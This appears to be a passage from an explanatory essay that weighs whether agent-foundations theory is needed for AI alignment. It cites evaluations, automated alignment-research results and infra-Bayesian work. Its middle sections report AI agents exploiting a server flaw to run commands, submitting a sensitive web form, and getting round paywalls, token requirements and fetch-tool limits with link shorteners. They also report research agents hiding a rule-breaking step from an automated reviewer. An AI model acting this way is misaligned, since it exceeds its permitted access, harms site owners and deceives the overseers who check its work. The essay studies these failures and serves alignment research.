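In the earlier notation, the alignment-prerequisite claim is (C and A) → T. The results in mathematics show that people can build a capable system without the theory (C without T). To refute the claim, someone also has to show that the system deserves trust (A), and no theorem can do that. Even if Lean checks every line of Alpöge's proof, that doesn't show what Claude would do with more power.

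Khaitan and colleagues found a small example of the difference. They had accidentally left a condition out of two of their 100 problems, and the model's answers relied on the omission. In one case, the wording allowed a certain number to be zero, and the equation then imposed no real condition. The answers were correct for the questions as written but didn't solve the problems mathematicians cared about. Experts were checking the answers, so the omissions did no harm.

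Anthropic found more worrying behavior in its own tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
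- used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

If the alignment-prerequisite claim is true, we would expect this from a capable system built without the theory, but there are more ordinary explanations. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks may also teach it to go around obstacles, and people decided to let it use live websites. Better training or more restricted access might solve the problem without anyone working out how an agent should reason about its copies. The theory might not have helped either, because even an agent whose reasoning people fully understand can have a goal that gives no weight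 to a website's rules.

There is also evidence on the other side. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour, and send it to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

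(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which favors methods that improve all of them. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the humans' best. The comparison favored the agents somewhat, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

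The agents made this progress by trial and error, without a theory of agency, so empirical methods can fix some alignment failures. But people already had tests for these failures, and the models were far weaker than the ones MIRI worried about. Chen and colleagues caution that results on ten failures don't directly apply to overall alignment. They also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer.

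Neither set of results shows whether agent foundations was the missing piece. Nobody has yet traced a serious failure to, say, the way a system reasons about counterfactuals and then fixed it with the theory after ordinary training had failed, which would show that it was. Nor has anyone yet built a very capable system without the theory and had strong grounds for trusting it in untested situations, which would show that it wasn't.

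### Whether anyone has used the theory

No developer of a leading system has publicly credited an agent-foundations result with helping to build it. The claim that such theory is useful for building capable AI could still be true, since companies keep many of their methods secret and might have made faster progress with a finished theory. But the field has produced little evidence for it so far.

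Researchers have started to build small systems with some of the ideas. Vanessa Kosoy and others developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't hold a complete hypothesis about their world. Such an agent considers sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst case among them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to agents that learn from rewards, and uses Newcomb's problem as an example. This gives some support to the usefulness claim, but these agents are far from being leading systems.

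The theory has been more useful for studying AI than for building it. Researchers who knew decision theory could see in advance why the training setup for Kimi would favor causal reasoning. Anthropic also checks its own models' attitudes to decision theory. According to Kundu and colleagues, its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to be more sympathetic to evidential decision theory. MIRI can't take all the credit for this, since philosophers were already debating Newcomb's problem in 1969. Logical induction is MIRI's own, and *What comes with cheap math* uses it to model how AI systems improve over time. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work, but leaves open whether this was faster than doing the mathematics by hand.
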